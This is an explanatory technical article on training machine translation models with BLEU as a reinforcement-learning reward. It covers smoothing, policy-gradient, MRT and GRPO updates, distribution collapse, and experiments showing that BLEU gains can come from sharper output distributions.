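# Training translation models with BLEU as the reward: what it does to their output and where it helps

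## What BLEU measures and why it became a training reward

BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, is a score for machine translation. It is based on counting the word sequences that a model's output shares with a human translation of the same text, called the reference translation. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002, and until recently almost every paper on machine translation reported it. Since 2015 researchers have also used it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its own attempts score. This trains the model directly to raise the score that researchers later use to evaluate it.

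BLEU measures a translation's overlap with the wording of one reference translation. Most sentences have many good translations, so a model can raise its BLEU score without translating any better. Whether that happens depends on how training changes the probabilities of the possible translations, and much of that change follows from how BLEU is calculated.

### How a translation model writes, and how it learns from references

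A neural translation model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network takes in the source sentence and the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and beam search carries several partial translations forward and keeps the most probable. The probability of a whole translation y for a source sentence x is the product of the steps:

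$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Large language models, which are now used for much translation, also generate text one token at a time.

Ordinary supervised training, or likelihood training, adjusts the network to make each reference translation more probable given its source sentence. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) gives the loss as the negative logarithm of the product above, which splits into one term per token. If the reference continues with "stop" and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.05, it adds 3.0. The loss does not depend on what the model would have written on its own.

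Two complaints about this procedure led to reward training, and *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) made both. The first is that the training loss grades the next word, while BLEU grades the finished output. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) added that likelihood training does not explicitly rank wrong outputs. Only the reference ever appears as a target, so nothing in the objective favours a nearly correct translation over gibberish.

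The other complaint is exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from the reference's preceding words, but in use it has to continue its own output. One odd word early on puts it in a situation that training never covered, and further errors can pile up from there.

A simple remedy for exposure bias would be to feed the model some of its own words during training and keep everything else the same. Data as Demonstrator does this, but Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that it can train the model on the wrong target. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the reference, so the model learns to write "walk" again. A score for the whole sentence avoids this because it doesn't require the output to match the reference word for word. It is less clear how much each problem matters in practice.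 On German–English translation, Data as Demonstrator raised greedy output from 17.74 to 20.12 BLEU and the BLEU reward raised it to 20.73, so most of the gain was available without a reward. On headline writing, Data as Demonstrator did worse than plain likelihood training, and only the reward method did better.

### The formula, and one wrong word

BLEU works with n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it. Without this clipping, an output that consisted of the word "medication" eight times over would have a perfect 1-gram precision against any reference with that word in it; with clipping, and a reference that has the word once, it gets 1/8. The score then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and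 multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP, which is there because precision alone would favour outputs that contain very little:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The output has length c and the reference has length r. The BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually report it multiplied by 100.

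Take the eight-word reference "the doctor says you must stop the medication". A model writes "discontinue" for "stop", the sixth word, and matches the rest. Seven of its eight words are in the reference. Two of the seven 2-grams contain the sixth word, which leaves 5/7. Three of the six 3-grams and three of the five 4-grams contain it too, which leaves 3/6 and 2/5. The lengths agree, so the brevity penalty is 1, and BLEU is

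$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{5}{7} \cdot \tfrac{3}{6} \cdot \tfrac{2}{5}\right)^{1/4} = 0.125^{1/4} \approx 0.595$$

If the translation has "double" in the same place, a patient who follows it takes twice the dose instead of none. Every count stays the same, so BLEU is again 0.595. The formula has no term for meaning, so all words that don't match are treated alike.

The position of an error does change the score. If the model keeps "stop" and writes "tablets" for the last word, only one n-gram of each length fails to match, and BLEU is 0.841. The penalty for leaving words out can also be fairly small. The fragment "you must stop the medication" has perfect precisions and a brevity penalty of $e^{-0.6}$, so it scores 0.549, a little below the sentence that doubles the dose.

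BLEU is still useful for comparing systems, because many such scoring errors average out over a test set of thousands of sentences. Stap summarizes the literature as showing that BLEU still reliably identifies poor translations and large improvements, but matches human judgments less closely when the translations are good. BLEU would also credit the synonym if a second reference contained "discontinue", but training data usually pair each source sentence with only one translation.

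### Scoring one sentence at a time

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole corpora. It adds up the matching n-grams and the total n-grams over all sentences before dividing, so a sentence without a matching 4-gram lowers the score only slightly. As Filipek (2025) notes in *TensorBLEU*, one score for a whole batch of outputs gives only a weak, averaged signal. Training needs a score for each output to separate good ones from bad ones.

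Applied to single sentences, the formula breaks easily. "The physician says you must discontinue the medication" is a faithful translation with six of eight words matching, but the two synonyms sit where they break all five 4-grams. One factor in the product is 0, and so BLEU is 0, the same as for an output in the wrong language. The usual cure is smoothing. Its simplest form, BLEU+1, adds one to both the matches and the total for every n, which turns 0/5 into 1/6 and brings the physician's sentence up to 0.369. (The sentence that doubles the dose rises as well, to 0.661.)

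Smoothing BLEU can make translations too short when a system is tuned for the smoothed score, as Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) found in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*. They used older statistical Arabic–English systems, in which an algorithm tunes the weights of a set of component scores. When the algorithm tuned for BLEU+1, a smoothed sentence-level BLEU, the translations of the tuning data were 0.981, 0.958 and 0.952 times the reference length in three set-ups. When it tuned for a corpus-level BLEU, the ratio was 1.000 in all three. A different tuning algorithm that normally gets length right also produced short translations when it used BLEU+1, with ratios between 0.974 and 0.986.

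Optimizing for BLEU+1 shortens translations partly because it raises the precisions but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged, which makes the penalty relatively weaker. The added match also raises precision more in a short output: with no matching 4-gram, an eight-word output gets a 4-gram precision of 1/6, and a five-word output gets 1/3. Adding one to the reference length as well corrected most of the shortening, with length ratios of 0.987 to 0.991, and raised BLEU on the test data by up to 0.65 points. The rest of the shortening comes from scoring each sentence in isolation, which removes the chance for long translations to offset short ones, as they can in corpus-level BLEU.

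These systems had few parameters compared with a neural network, which might respond differently. But the imbalance is in BLEU+1 itself, so anyone who uses it as a reward inherits the problem. In one set-up, tuning for BLEU+1 gave the higher average sentence score (32.03 against 31.50) but the lower corpus BLEU (26.96 against 27.06). A BLEU reward is meant to train a system on the score used to test it, and a sentence-level reward differs slightly from that corpus-level score.

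The BLEU computed during training also differs from the BLEU in a results table. Published scores mostly come from SacreBLEU, a standard program that splits text into words in a fixed way. Filipek's tool instead runs on the graphics processor and counts n-grams over the model's own token IDs. This cuts the time to score 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens from 764 to 19 milliseconds, but the score depends on how the model splits words into tokens, and Filipek advises against publishing it.

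Wu and colleagues avoided smoothing by using their own score, GLEU. It counts all matching n-grams of lengths 1 to 4 together, then divides that count by the number of n-grams in the output to get precision and by the number in the reference to get recall. GLEU is the smaller of the two. Recall penalizes short outputs, as the brevity penalty does in BLEU, and an output with no matching 4-gram can still score above zero. Another alternative, chrF, compares sequences of characters and combines precision and recall, so a word with a different ending still gets partial credit. Its variant chrF++ also compares single words and word pairs.

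| Output, against "the doctor says you must stop the medication" | BLEU | BLEU+1 | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor says you must stop the tablets | 0.841 | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| the doctor says you must discontinue the medication | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.654 |
| the doctor says you must double the medication | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.654 |
| you must stop the medication | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.538 |
| the physician says you must discontinue the medication | 0 | 0.369 | 0.385 |

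The repairs remove the zero. They leave the order of the five outputs untouched, with the faithful paraphrase in last place.

### Sample, score, reinforce

BLEU can't simply replace the likelihood loss, because ordinary training follows the slope of the loss and BLEU has no useful slope. A small change in the network shifts the probabilities slightly, but the BLEU score stays the same until a word in the output changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the score.

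During training, the model samples one or more translations of a source sentence, and a program scores each against the reference. The training step then makes translations that score above a baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. The baseline is an estimate of the average reward. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression to predict it, while Wu and colleagues used the mean score of 15 samples for the same sentence. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), used in much of the recent work, subtracts the sampled group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.

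Suppose a model samples three of the outputs in the table: the one with "discontinue", the one with "double", and the one with both "physician" and "discontinue". Under BLEU+1 their mean reward is 0.564, with the first two above it and the third below. The training step therefore reinforces the dangerous error exactly as much as the good synonym, and makes a correct translation less likely. This one sample proves little about a whole training run, since a good model should rarely produce "double", but it shows that BLEU can reward a dangerous error more than a correct translation.

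A BLEU reward also adds no new human judgement. *RL in NMT*, a blog post from a translation research group at Heidelberg University, stresses that these rewards are simulated, since nobody rates the output and a program computes the score from the same reference translation that likelihood training already uses. Any benefit must come from using that reference differently, by training the model on its own outputs and scoring whole sentences.

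Researchers began tuning statistical translation systems for BLEU in 2003, before neural translation, using a method that could handle only a handful of weights. Ranzato and colleagues first trained neural models for BLEU in 2015. Their main obstacle was the number of possible outputs. An untrained model choosing from some 10,000 words at each of 10 to 30 positions almost never produces an output worth reinforcing, and they couldn't get reward training from scratch to converge. So they started with a model trained on likelihood, applied the reward only to the last two or three words of each sentence, and extended it backwards in stages until it covered the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues also trained on likelihood until the model stopped improving, then trained on a mix of likelihood and the reward.

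In 2025 and 2026, researchers again used BLEU as a reward, this time for large language models. Pre-training gives these models a passable translation ability to start from, which removes the 2015 obstacle. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO, without a supervised translation stage first, and sampled eight outputs per prompt. An output in the required format received a reward of 1 plus its BLEU score, and any other output received a fixed penalty. For speech translation, *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (Dong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tried sentence-level BLEU and chrF++ as rewards. Neither was consistently better, but the model's transcripts had slightly fewer errors with chrF++, so the paper kept it. *RVLF* (2025), a sign-language system, uses a weighted sum of BLEU and ROUGE, a related overlap score from summarisation.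 *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU outside translation, as a reward for following instructions.

The choice of reward matters even among scores that all count overlap. In the summarisation experiments of Ranzato and colleagues, a model trained on BLEU scored 9.32 BLEU, one trained with plain likelihood scored 8.16, and one trained on ROUGE scored 5.80. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) reported the same pattern for spoken question answering, where training on a metric gave the best result on that metric, usually with somewhat worse results on the others.

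The main alternatives to BLEU as a reward are learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. They can therefore give a high score to a good translation whose wording differs from the reference. COMET uses the source, the output and the reference, while COMETKiwi uses only the source and the output. Feng and colleagues used COMETKiwi both in place of BLEU and added to it.

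## What the mathematics predicts

Reward training raises the average score of the translations that a model samples. Let R(y) be the BLEU score of an output y against the reference, and let θ stand for the parameters of the network. For a source sentence x, the average score, or expected reward, is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Training tries to maximize J over all source sentences. The sum covers every possible output, and *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) points out that there are far too many outputs to compute it exactly. All the methods below estimate it from samples.

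### How a BLEU score becomes an update

To improve J, training needs its slope with respect to θ, written ∇J. The score R(y) of a fixed output does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities contribute. Because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

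The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. The program samples a translation, computes the change to the network that would make that translation more probable, and multiplies the change by the translation's BLEU score. This is the policy gradient, and its basic form is called REINFORCE. Likelihood training takes the same kind of step, but with the reference in place of the sample and a multiplier of 1.

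The multiplier can come from any source of scores. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) notes that human feedback could replace BLEU. Every token in the sampled sentence gets the same multiplier, whether or not that token was a mistake.

Subtracting a baseline b from the score changes the individual updates but not the expected update. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0, and the contribution of b averages to 0.

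For a single word choice the expected update has a simple form. Before computing probabilities, the network gives each word j a raw score, its logit $z_j$. If $R_j$ is the average reward for choosing word j, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = p_j\,(R_j - J)$$

A word becomes more likely when its average reward is higher than the current average. The update is also proportional to the word's own probability, so a better word that the model rarely picks becomes more likely only slowly.

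Minimum risk training (MRT) came to neural translation with Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. It collects a set S of sampled translations and renormalises their probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the set:

$$\tilde J = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, R(y), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

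Shen and colleagues wrote this as a loss to minimise, with negative BLEU as the risk, which comes to the same thing. They drew 100 samples, removed duplicates and added the reference to the set. The exponent α flattens the distribution. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) used BLEU+1 with 20 samples and α = 0.005. At that value, a translation that is a million times more probable than another gets only 7% more weight. Differentiating gives

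$$\nabla \tilde J = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \bar R\bigr)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\bar R$ is the Q-weighted mean score of the set. MRT thus has a baseline built in.

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses the normalised score as the multiplier. For output i in a group of G, this score, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

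where μ is the mean of the group's G scores and σ is their standard deviation.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate the baseline, and GRPO saves that cost by using the group average. Because the group is its only yardstick, GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The full objective averages the following term over the tokens of each output, and then over the outputs in the group:

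$$\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here ρ is the probability of the token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that drew the sample, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When training takes several steps on the same samples, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability much further than a factor of 1 ± ε. With one step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. The update then follows the policy gradient with $A_i$ in place of the BLEU score, plus a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from a reference model, usually the starting one.

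The table gives the multipliers for the previous section's three medication sentences, whose reference is "the doctor says you must stop the medication".

| Output | BLEU+1 (plain policy gradient) | Minus the sample mean | GRPO | MRT with the reference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor says you must discontinue the medication | 0.661 | +0.097 | +0.71 | −0.012 |
| the doctor says you must double the medication | 0.661 | +0.097 | +0.71 | −0.012 |
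| the physician says you must discontinue the medication | 0.369 | −0.194 | −1.41 | −0.304 |
| the reference itself | 1 (not sampled) | – | – | +0.327 |

(The MRT column leaves out the factor αQ, which is nearly equal for all four sentences at α = 0.005.) The plain policy gradient reinforces every sentence, including the faithful paraphrase in the third row. The two methods that subtract the sample mean suppress that paraphrase. Adding the reference to MRT's set lifts the mean score above those of the other three sentences, so the update raises only the reference's probability and comes closer to likelihood training. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) discusses this practice. It ensures that a good translation is always in the set, but it can destabilise training when the reference is very unlike anything the model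 would write.

Feng and colleagues give an output in the wrong format a reward of −3. One such output among eight raises the standard deviation to about 1.4, and dividing by it shrinks a gap of 0.2 BLEU between two of the others to 0.14. Until the model has learned the format, BLEU has little influence in such groups.

### Why expected reward favours a single translation

J is an average of BLEU scores weighted by the probabilities of the translations, so it is linear in those probabilities. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, and it equals that member only when all the weight is on it. J is therefore highest when a single translation has probability 1, unless two outputs tie for the best score. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and regard it as an unavoidable result of maximising reward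 alone. Shen and colleagues' three-candidate example shows the same tendency. The risk falls from −0.71 to −0.83 when the best candidate's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and it would be −1 at probability 1.

For a single sentence pair considered alone, BLEU training and likelihood training have the same optimum. The reference gets the highest BLEU score, and likelihood training would also give it probability 1 if the network could memorise every pair. The optima differ when the model represents sources similarly but their references are different.

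Take the German sentence "Sie erzählten uns, dass das Schloss alt sei". "Schloss" can mean a castle or a lock, so the translation is either "they told us that the castle was old" or "they told us that the lock was old". Suppose the model can't tell which one is meant, and 60% of the references for such sentences have "castle". Likelihood training maximises

$$0.6 \log a + 0.4 \log (1 - a)$$

where a is the probability of "castle". The maximum is at a = 0.60, so the model's probabilities reproduce the proportions in the data.

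Under BLEU, the right word earns 1 and the wrong word 0.595, because it is the sixth of eight words, as in the medication example. Always writing "castle" earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.595 = 0.838 on average. Always writing "lock" earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.595 = 0.757. For any mixture,

$$J(a) = 0.838\,a + 0.757\,(1 - a) = 0.757 + 0.081\,a$$

This is a straight line that rises all the way to a = 1, so reward training keeps raising the probability of "castle" past its proportion in the data, until "lock" has no probability left. Likelihood training could never end there, because a single reference with "lock" would make the loss infinite, whereas the same mistake lowers BLEU by 0.405.

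Whether this collapse does harm depends on how people use the model. Greedy decoding already writes "castle" at a = 0.60, so its output stays the same. Sampled output becomes more accurate overall, since a model that samples "castle" 60% of the time is right in 52% of cases and one that always writes it is right in 60%. But the collapsed model gets every lock sentence wrong, where before the collapse it translated two in five correctly. Its probabilities also no longer show that the sentence was ambiguous, which matters for programs that flag doubtful translations or offer alternatives.

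The same arithmetic applies to synonyms. If 60% of references use "stop" and 40% use "discontinue", and the source gives no reason to prefer either, training with a BLEU reward drives the probability of "discontinue" to zero, even though both are correct. The BLEU score doesn't show whether training has removed a valid synonym or an error.

The prediction changes when the context identifies the sense, because the probabilities are conditional on the source sentence. If the source mentions a key, nearly all the references have "lock", so writing "lock" earns close to 1 and writing "castle" close to 0.595. If the model has learned to use that clue, reward training pushes it towards "lock", which is correct. A clue that makes "lock" only 70% likely is enough for training to push the model to write "lock" every time. Reward training thus favours the most likely sense in each context the model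 can distinguish, even if another sense is more common overall. The senses at risk of disappearing are those whose clues the model has not learned to use.

MRT and GRPO push the model in the same direction in this example, but GRPO also discards the size of the error. If a group of eight contains "castle" five times and "lock" three times, and the reference has "castle", the advantages are +0.77 for each "castle" and −1.29 for each "lock". If the reference has "lock", the signs flip. These advantages would be the same if the wrong word lowered BLEU by 0.01 instead of 0.405, because the standard deviation shrinks with the gap. The two kinds of reference therefore produce equally strong updates in opposite directions, and the net update favors the word used in 60% of the references.

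The output with the highest expected BLEU may even be one that no translator would write. Leaving the noun out, as in "they told us that the was old", scores 0.613 whatever the noun should have been, slightly more than the 0.595 for a wrong noun. A guess still has the higher expected score if it has at least a 4.5% chance of being right. For an unfamiliar name with dozens of possible spellings, though, a BLEU reward can favour leaving it out.

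### What restrains the collapse

One remedy is to reward the model for keeping its options open. An entropy bonus adds the entropy H of the output distribution to the objective, with a weight τ:

$$J + \tau H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

The optimum is now a distribution over outputs, in which each option's probability is proportional to exp(R/τ), where R is its average reward. If "castle" and "lock" are the only options, "castle" has a probability of 0.60 at τ = 0.2 and more than 0.999 at τ = 0.01. The 0.60 matches the 60% in the data only by coincidence. If 90% of references had "castle", its probability at τ = 0.2 would be 0.84.

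A full vocabulary creates a bigger problem, because the bonus also rewards spreading probability over wrong words. Suppose 30,000 other words each score 0.595 in that position. At τ = 0.2, the optimum gives these wrong words more than 99.9% of the probability. Holding them to about 1% in total requires lowering τ to roughly 0.016, which returns "castle" to 0.98. No single weight both suppresses the wrong words and leaves "lock" a meaningful probability. Entropy bonuses can still help a real training run, which stops well before the optimum. *Exploring Supervised and Unsupervised Rewards in Machine Translation* (Ive, Wang and colleagues, 2021) built translation models with one.

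A penalty for departing from the starting model avoids the problem with nonsense. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$J - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model. *SuperHF* (2023) gives the optimum:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, \exp\bigl(R(y)/\beta\bigr)$$

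The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. If likelihood training gave "castle" a probability of 0.60, then β = 0.2 raises it to 0.69 and β = 0.01 raises it to above 0.999. A wrong word with a starting probability of one in a million falls to about a third of that at β = 0.2, so the number of such words no longer matters. But a small β still allows near-total collapse, and any finite β moves the model somewhat past the proportions in the data.

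Many recent runs do without this restraint. Feng and colleagues set β to 0, as does *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) in work on mathematical reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that the penalty held back the length of the responses while quality improved with or without it. They compared β = 0.01 with β = 0 using COMETKiwi as the reward, and looked at scores and response length, so the comparison says little about diversity under BLEU. (*DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, but because GRPO rescales the rewards, its values of β are not comparable with those in the castle example.)

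The third restraint is a mixed loss, which keeps likelihood training going alongside the reward. In the version that Wu and colleagues used for Google's 2016 system, training maximises

$$\alpha \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) + J(\theta)$$

where y* is the reference and α is a weight, unrelated to MRT's exponent. The logarithm keeps "lock" from ever reaching zero, but a small weight allows it to come close. Google's α was 0.017. With that weight and GLEU as the reward, "castle" settles at about 0.92.

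The scale of the reward matters as much as the weight. Wu, Tian and colleagues weighted the likelihood term by α and the reward term by 1 − α, and multiplied each BLEU score by the length of the reference. With equal weights, the probability of "castle" ends up at 0.62 if the reward is plain BLEU, and at 0.73 if BLEU is multiplied by the reference's length of eight words. It is therefore hard to judge from a published weight how strongly the likelihood term restrains the reward without knowing the reward's scale.

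Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, found a way to bring the reward into likelihood training itself. Their method, RAML, never samples from the model. It samples altered versions of the reference, with probability

$$q(y \mid y^*) \propto \exp\bigl(R(y, y^*)/\tau\bigr)$$

and then trains on them as if they were references. Norouzi and colleagues showed that RAML minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, while expected reward with an entropy bonus minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. If the model can match q exactly for every sentence pair, both have the same optimum.

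The model can't do so for the castle sentence, because one distribution has to serve both kinds of reference. The outcome then depends on the direction of the divergence. RAML averages the targets for the two references, and at τ = 0.01 it gives "castle" a probability of 0.60. Expected reward with the entropy bonus averages the rewards first, and at the same τ it gives "castle" a probability above 0.999. RAML uses a sequence-level score without being pulled towards a single answer, which suggests that the collapse comes from the objective rather than from BLEU itself.

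There is less evidence on how well RAML works with BLEU, because Norouzi and colleagues sampled according to the number of changed words and left sampling by BLEU to future work. On English–French translation, their best setting raised average BLEU from 36.50 to 36.91.

### Rare options and constant rewards

All these optima are calculated as if training used every output in proportion to its probability, but in practice it uses only a small sample. An option with probability 0.02 has only a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 8 samples (1 − 0.98⁸). The chance rises to 33% with 20 samples and 73% with the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used.

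Suppose the source mentions a key and the reference has "lock", but the model gives "castle" a probability of 0.98 and "lock" 0.02. Always choosing "lock" would maximize the reward, but in 85% of groups all eight samples have "castle". If those samples agree in everything else, their scores are equal, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. Even without sampling noise, the formula for a single word choice shows that the probability of "lock" would rise about thirteen times more slowly from 0.02 than from 0.5. GRPO partly makes up for this by giving a lone "lock" among seven samples of "castle" an advantage of +2.65, but only in groups where "lock" is sampled.

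Likelihood training avoids this difficulty because the model learns "lock" from the reference even if it would not have produced the word itself. A BLEU reward is therefore better suited to choosing among translations that already have a reasonable probability under the model than to teaching it new ones. Adding the reference to the sampled set, as in MRT, restores some of the benefit of likelihood training.

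Sampling has another effect, which does not depend on the reward. Suppose every output gets a reward of 1. J is then constant and the expected update is zero, but individual updates still change the model. If the most likely word has probability 0.9, a sample picks it nine times in ten, and its logit rises by 0.1 units each time. One time in ten, the sample picks another word, and the most likely word's logit falls by 0.9 units. Nine updates in ten therefore make the most likely word more probable, even though the changes average to zero.

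Choshen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation. They took 10,000 next-word distributions based on the output of a trained translation model and applied one policy-gradient step to each with a constant reward. The update was far more likely to raise the top word's probability than to lower it. They argue that this matters in real training because a model rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts the rare large correction never happens. The distributions would then become peakier for reasons unrelated to translation quality. However, the simulation treats each context separately. In a real network all contexts share parameters, so a correction in one can carry over to others.

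BLEU is never negative, so a plain BLEU reward contains a constant part of this kind. Subtracting a baseline removes it. For example, if every output scores 1 and the baseline is 1, each update is zero. GRPO's group average and the mean built into MRT have the same effect. The group average also cancels the 1 point that Feng and colleagues award for correct format, as long as every output in the group has the format right. Choshen and colleagues' argument therefore applies mainly to policy gradients without a baseline. A baseline does not remove the pull towards a single translation that comes from linearity.

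### Where MRT converges

Choshen and colleagues also proved that MRT does not maximise expected reward. Their counterexample has three outcomes, a, b and c, with rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. One parameter θ between 0 and 0.5 controls all three probabilities:

$$p(a) = \theta, \qquad p(b) = 2\theta^2, \qquad p(c) = 1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$$

Raising θ makes the best outcome more likely, but also the worst. The expected reward is

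$$J(\theta) = \theta + 0.5\,(1 - \theta - 2\theta^2) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\theta - \theta^2$$

and it peaks at θ = 0.25. MRT with two samples per step converges to about 0.295 instead. It overshoots because renormalising within each pair changes how much each comparison counts. When the samples are y₁ and y₂, the policy gradient with a mean baseline weights the difference between their rewards by 1/4. MRT at α = 1 weights it by Q(y₁)Q(y₂), which is 1/4 for equally probable outcomes and less for unequal ones. Comparisons between a common and a rare outcome therefore count for too little.

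The loss in this example is small. Expected reward is 0.5605 where MRT settles and 0.5625 at the peak. Choshen and colleagues add that a change of variable could put the two parameter values arbitrarily far apart, but this would not change the two rewards. The gap in reward might be larger in other examples, so the proof still removes any general guarantee.

The counterexample also uses α = 1. With α = 0.005, which is common in translation, Q is almost uniform, the weights are all close to 1/4, and the same example converges to 0.250. The bias that remains in practice comes mostly from removing duplicates, which counts a translation once even if the model sampled it ten times, and from adding the reference. Even with these biases, MRT had the highest BLEU of all the reward methods in both settings that Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested, although it drew five samples per sentence while the others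 drew one.

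## Experiments on how the output distribution changes

Experiments on real translation models show that reward training concentrates a model's probability on fewer translations, as the mathematics predicts. Researchers disagree about whether the higher BLEU scores come from what the model learns from the reward or merely from this concentration. Their results are easy to misread because papers use "diversity" to mean three different things.

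### Three meanings of diversity

Next-word spread is how evenly a model divides its probability among the possible next words at one position in a sentence. Researchers measure it by entropy, by the probability of the most likely word, or by the total probability of the ten most likely words. Sample variety is how much a model's translations differ when it samples several for the same source sentence. Vocabulary range is how many different words a model uses across a test set.

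A model can lose next-word spread and sample variety without losing vocabulary range. Suppose it always writes "castle" when the source sentence describes a building and "lock" when it mentions a key. Ten sampled translations of either sentence would all use the same noun, but both nouns would still appear across the model's translations of the test set. Neither of the two main experiments on translation measured vocabulary range.

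### The same gain from a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues, whose 2019 paper appeared at a conference in 2020, measured only how spread out the next-word probabilities were. They first simulated a single word choice with a model that had one adjustable score for each of 30,715 tokens and took no source sentence as input. The starting scores came from a trained Transformer, the standard network design for translation. The target token earned a reward of 2, the other tokens among the ten most probable at the start earned 1, and the rest earned 0.

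The target became the most probable output within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number Choshen and colleagues estimate for a real training run. The distribution itself sharpened within a few hundred steps. By step 100,000, its entropy had fallen from 3 to about 0.001, which means that nearly all the probability was on one output.

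The formula for a single word choice shows how the favourite pulls ahead. Say the favourite has probability 0.5, the target 0.05, the other eight tokens of the top ten 0.2 between them, and the remaining thousands 0.25. The average reward is then

$$J = 0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.05 \cdot 2 + 0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.8$$

The favourite's logit rises in proportion to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10, and the target's in proportion to 0.05 × (2 − 0.8) = 0.06, so the target falls further behind even though its reward is twice as large. This continues until the worthless tokens have lost enough probability to bring J close to 1, and by then the favourite is far ahead.

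The simulation favored reward training in some ways. The rewards had no noise, and the learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual rate for translation models, because smaller rates produced no improvement. It also put reward training at a disadvantage by treating each word choice in isolation, whereas a real network can apply what it learns in one context to others.

Choshen and colleagues also simulated MRT, with 20 samples and α = 0.005. The target again rose to first place when it started second and had difficulty doing so when it started third, but the distribution sharpened only a little. They attribute the slight sharpening to MRT comparing sampled words with one another, so that words outside the sample do not lose probability.

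They then trained a full German–English model. To calculate the reward for each sampled word, they had the model complete the sentence 20 times and averaged the BLEU scores of the completions. The average entropy of the next-word distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82, measured on 1,000 contexts before training and another 1,000 after. If these figures use natural logarithms, that is like going from an even choice among roughly 30 words to one among roughly 17. BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73.

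The next experiment repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every word, so the reward did not depend on translation quality. BLEU still rose to 30.72.

From this, Choshen and colleagues inferred that the gain might come at least partly from peakiness rather than from the reward. Earlier work on text generation had already obtained similar gains just by making the distributions peakier. And when Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline so that the expected reward was zero, the model stopped learning. A baseline normally speeds up learning, as it did in their simulations, so this result suggests that the model had not been learning from the informative part of the reward.

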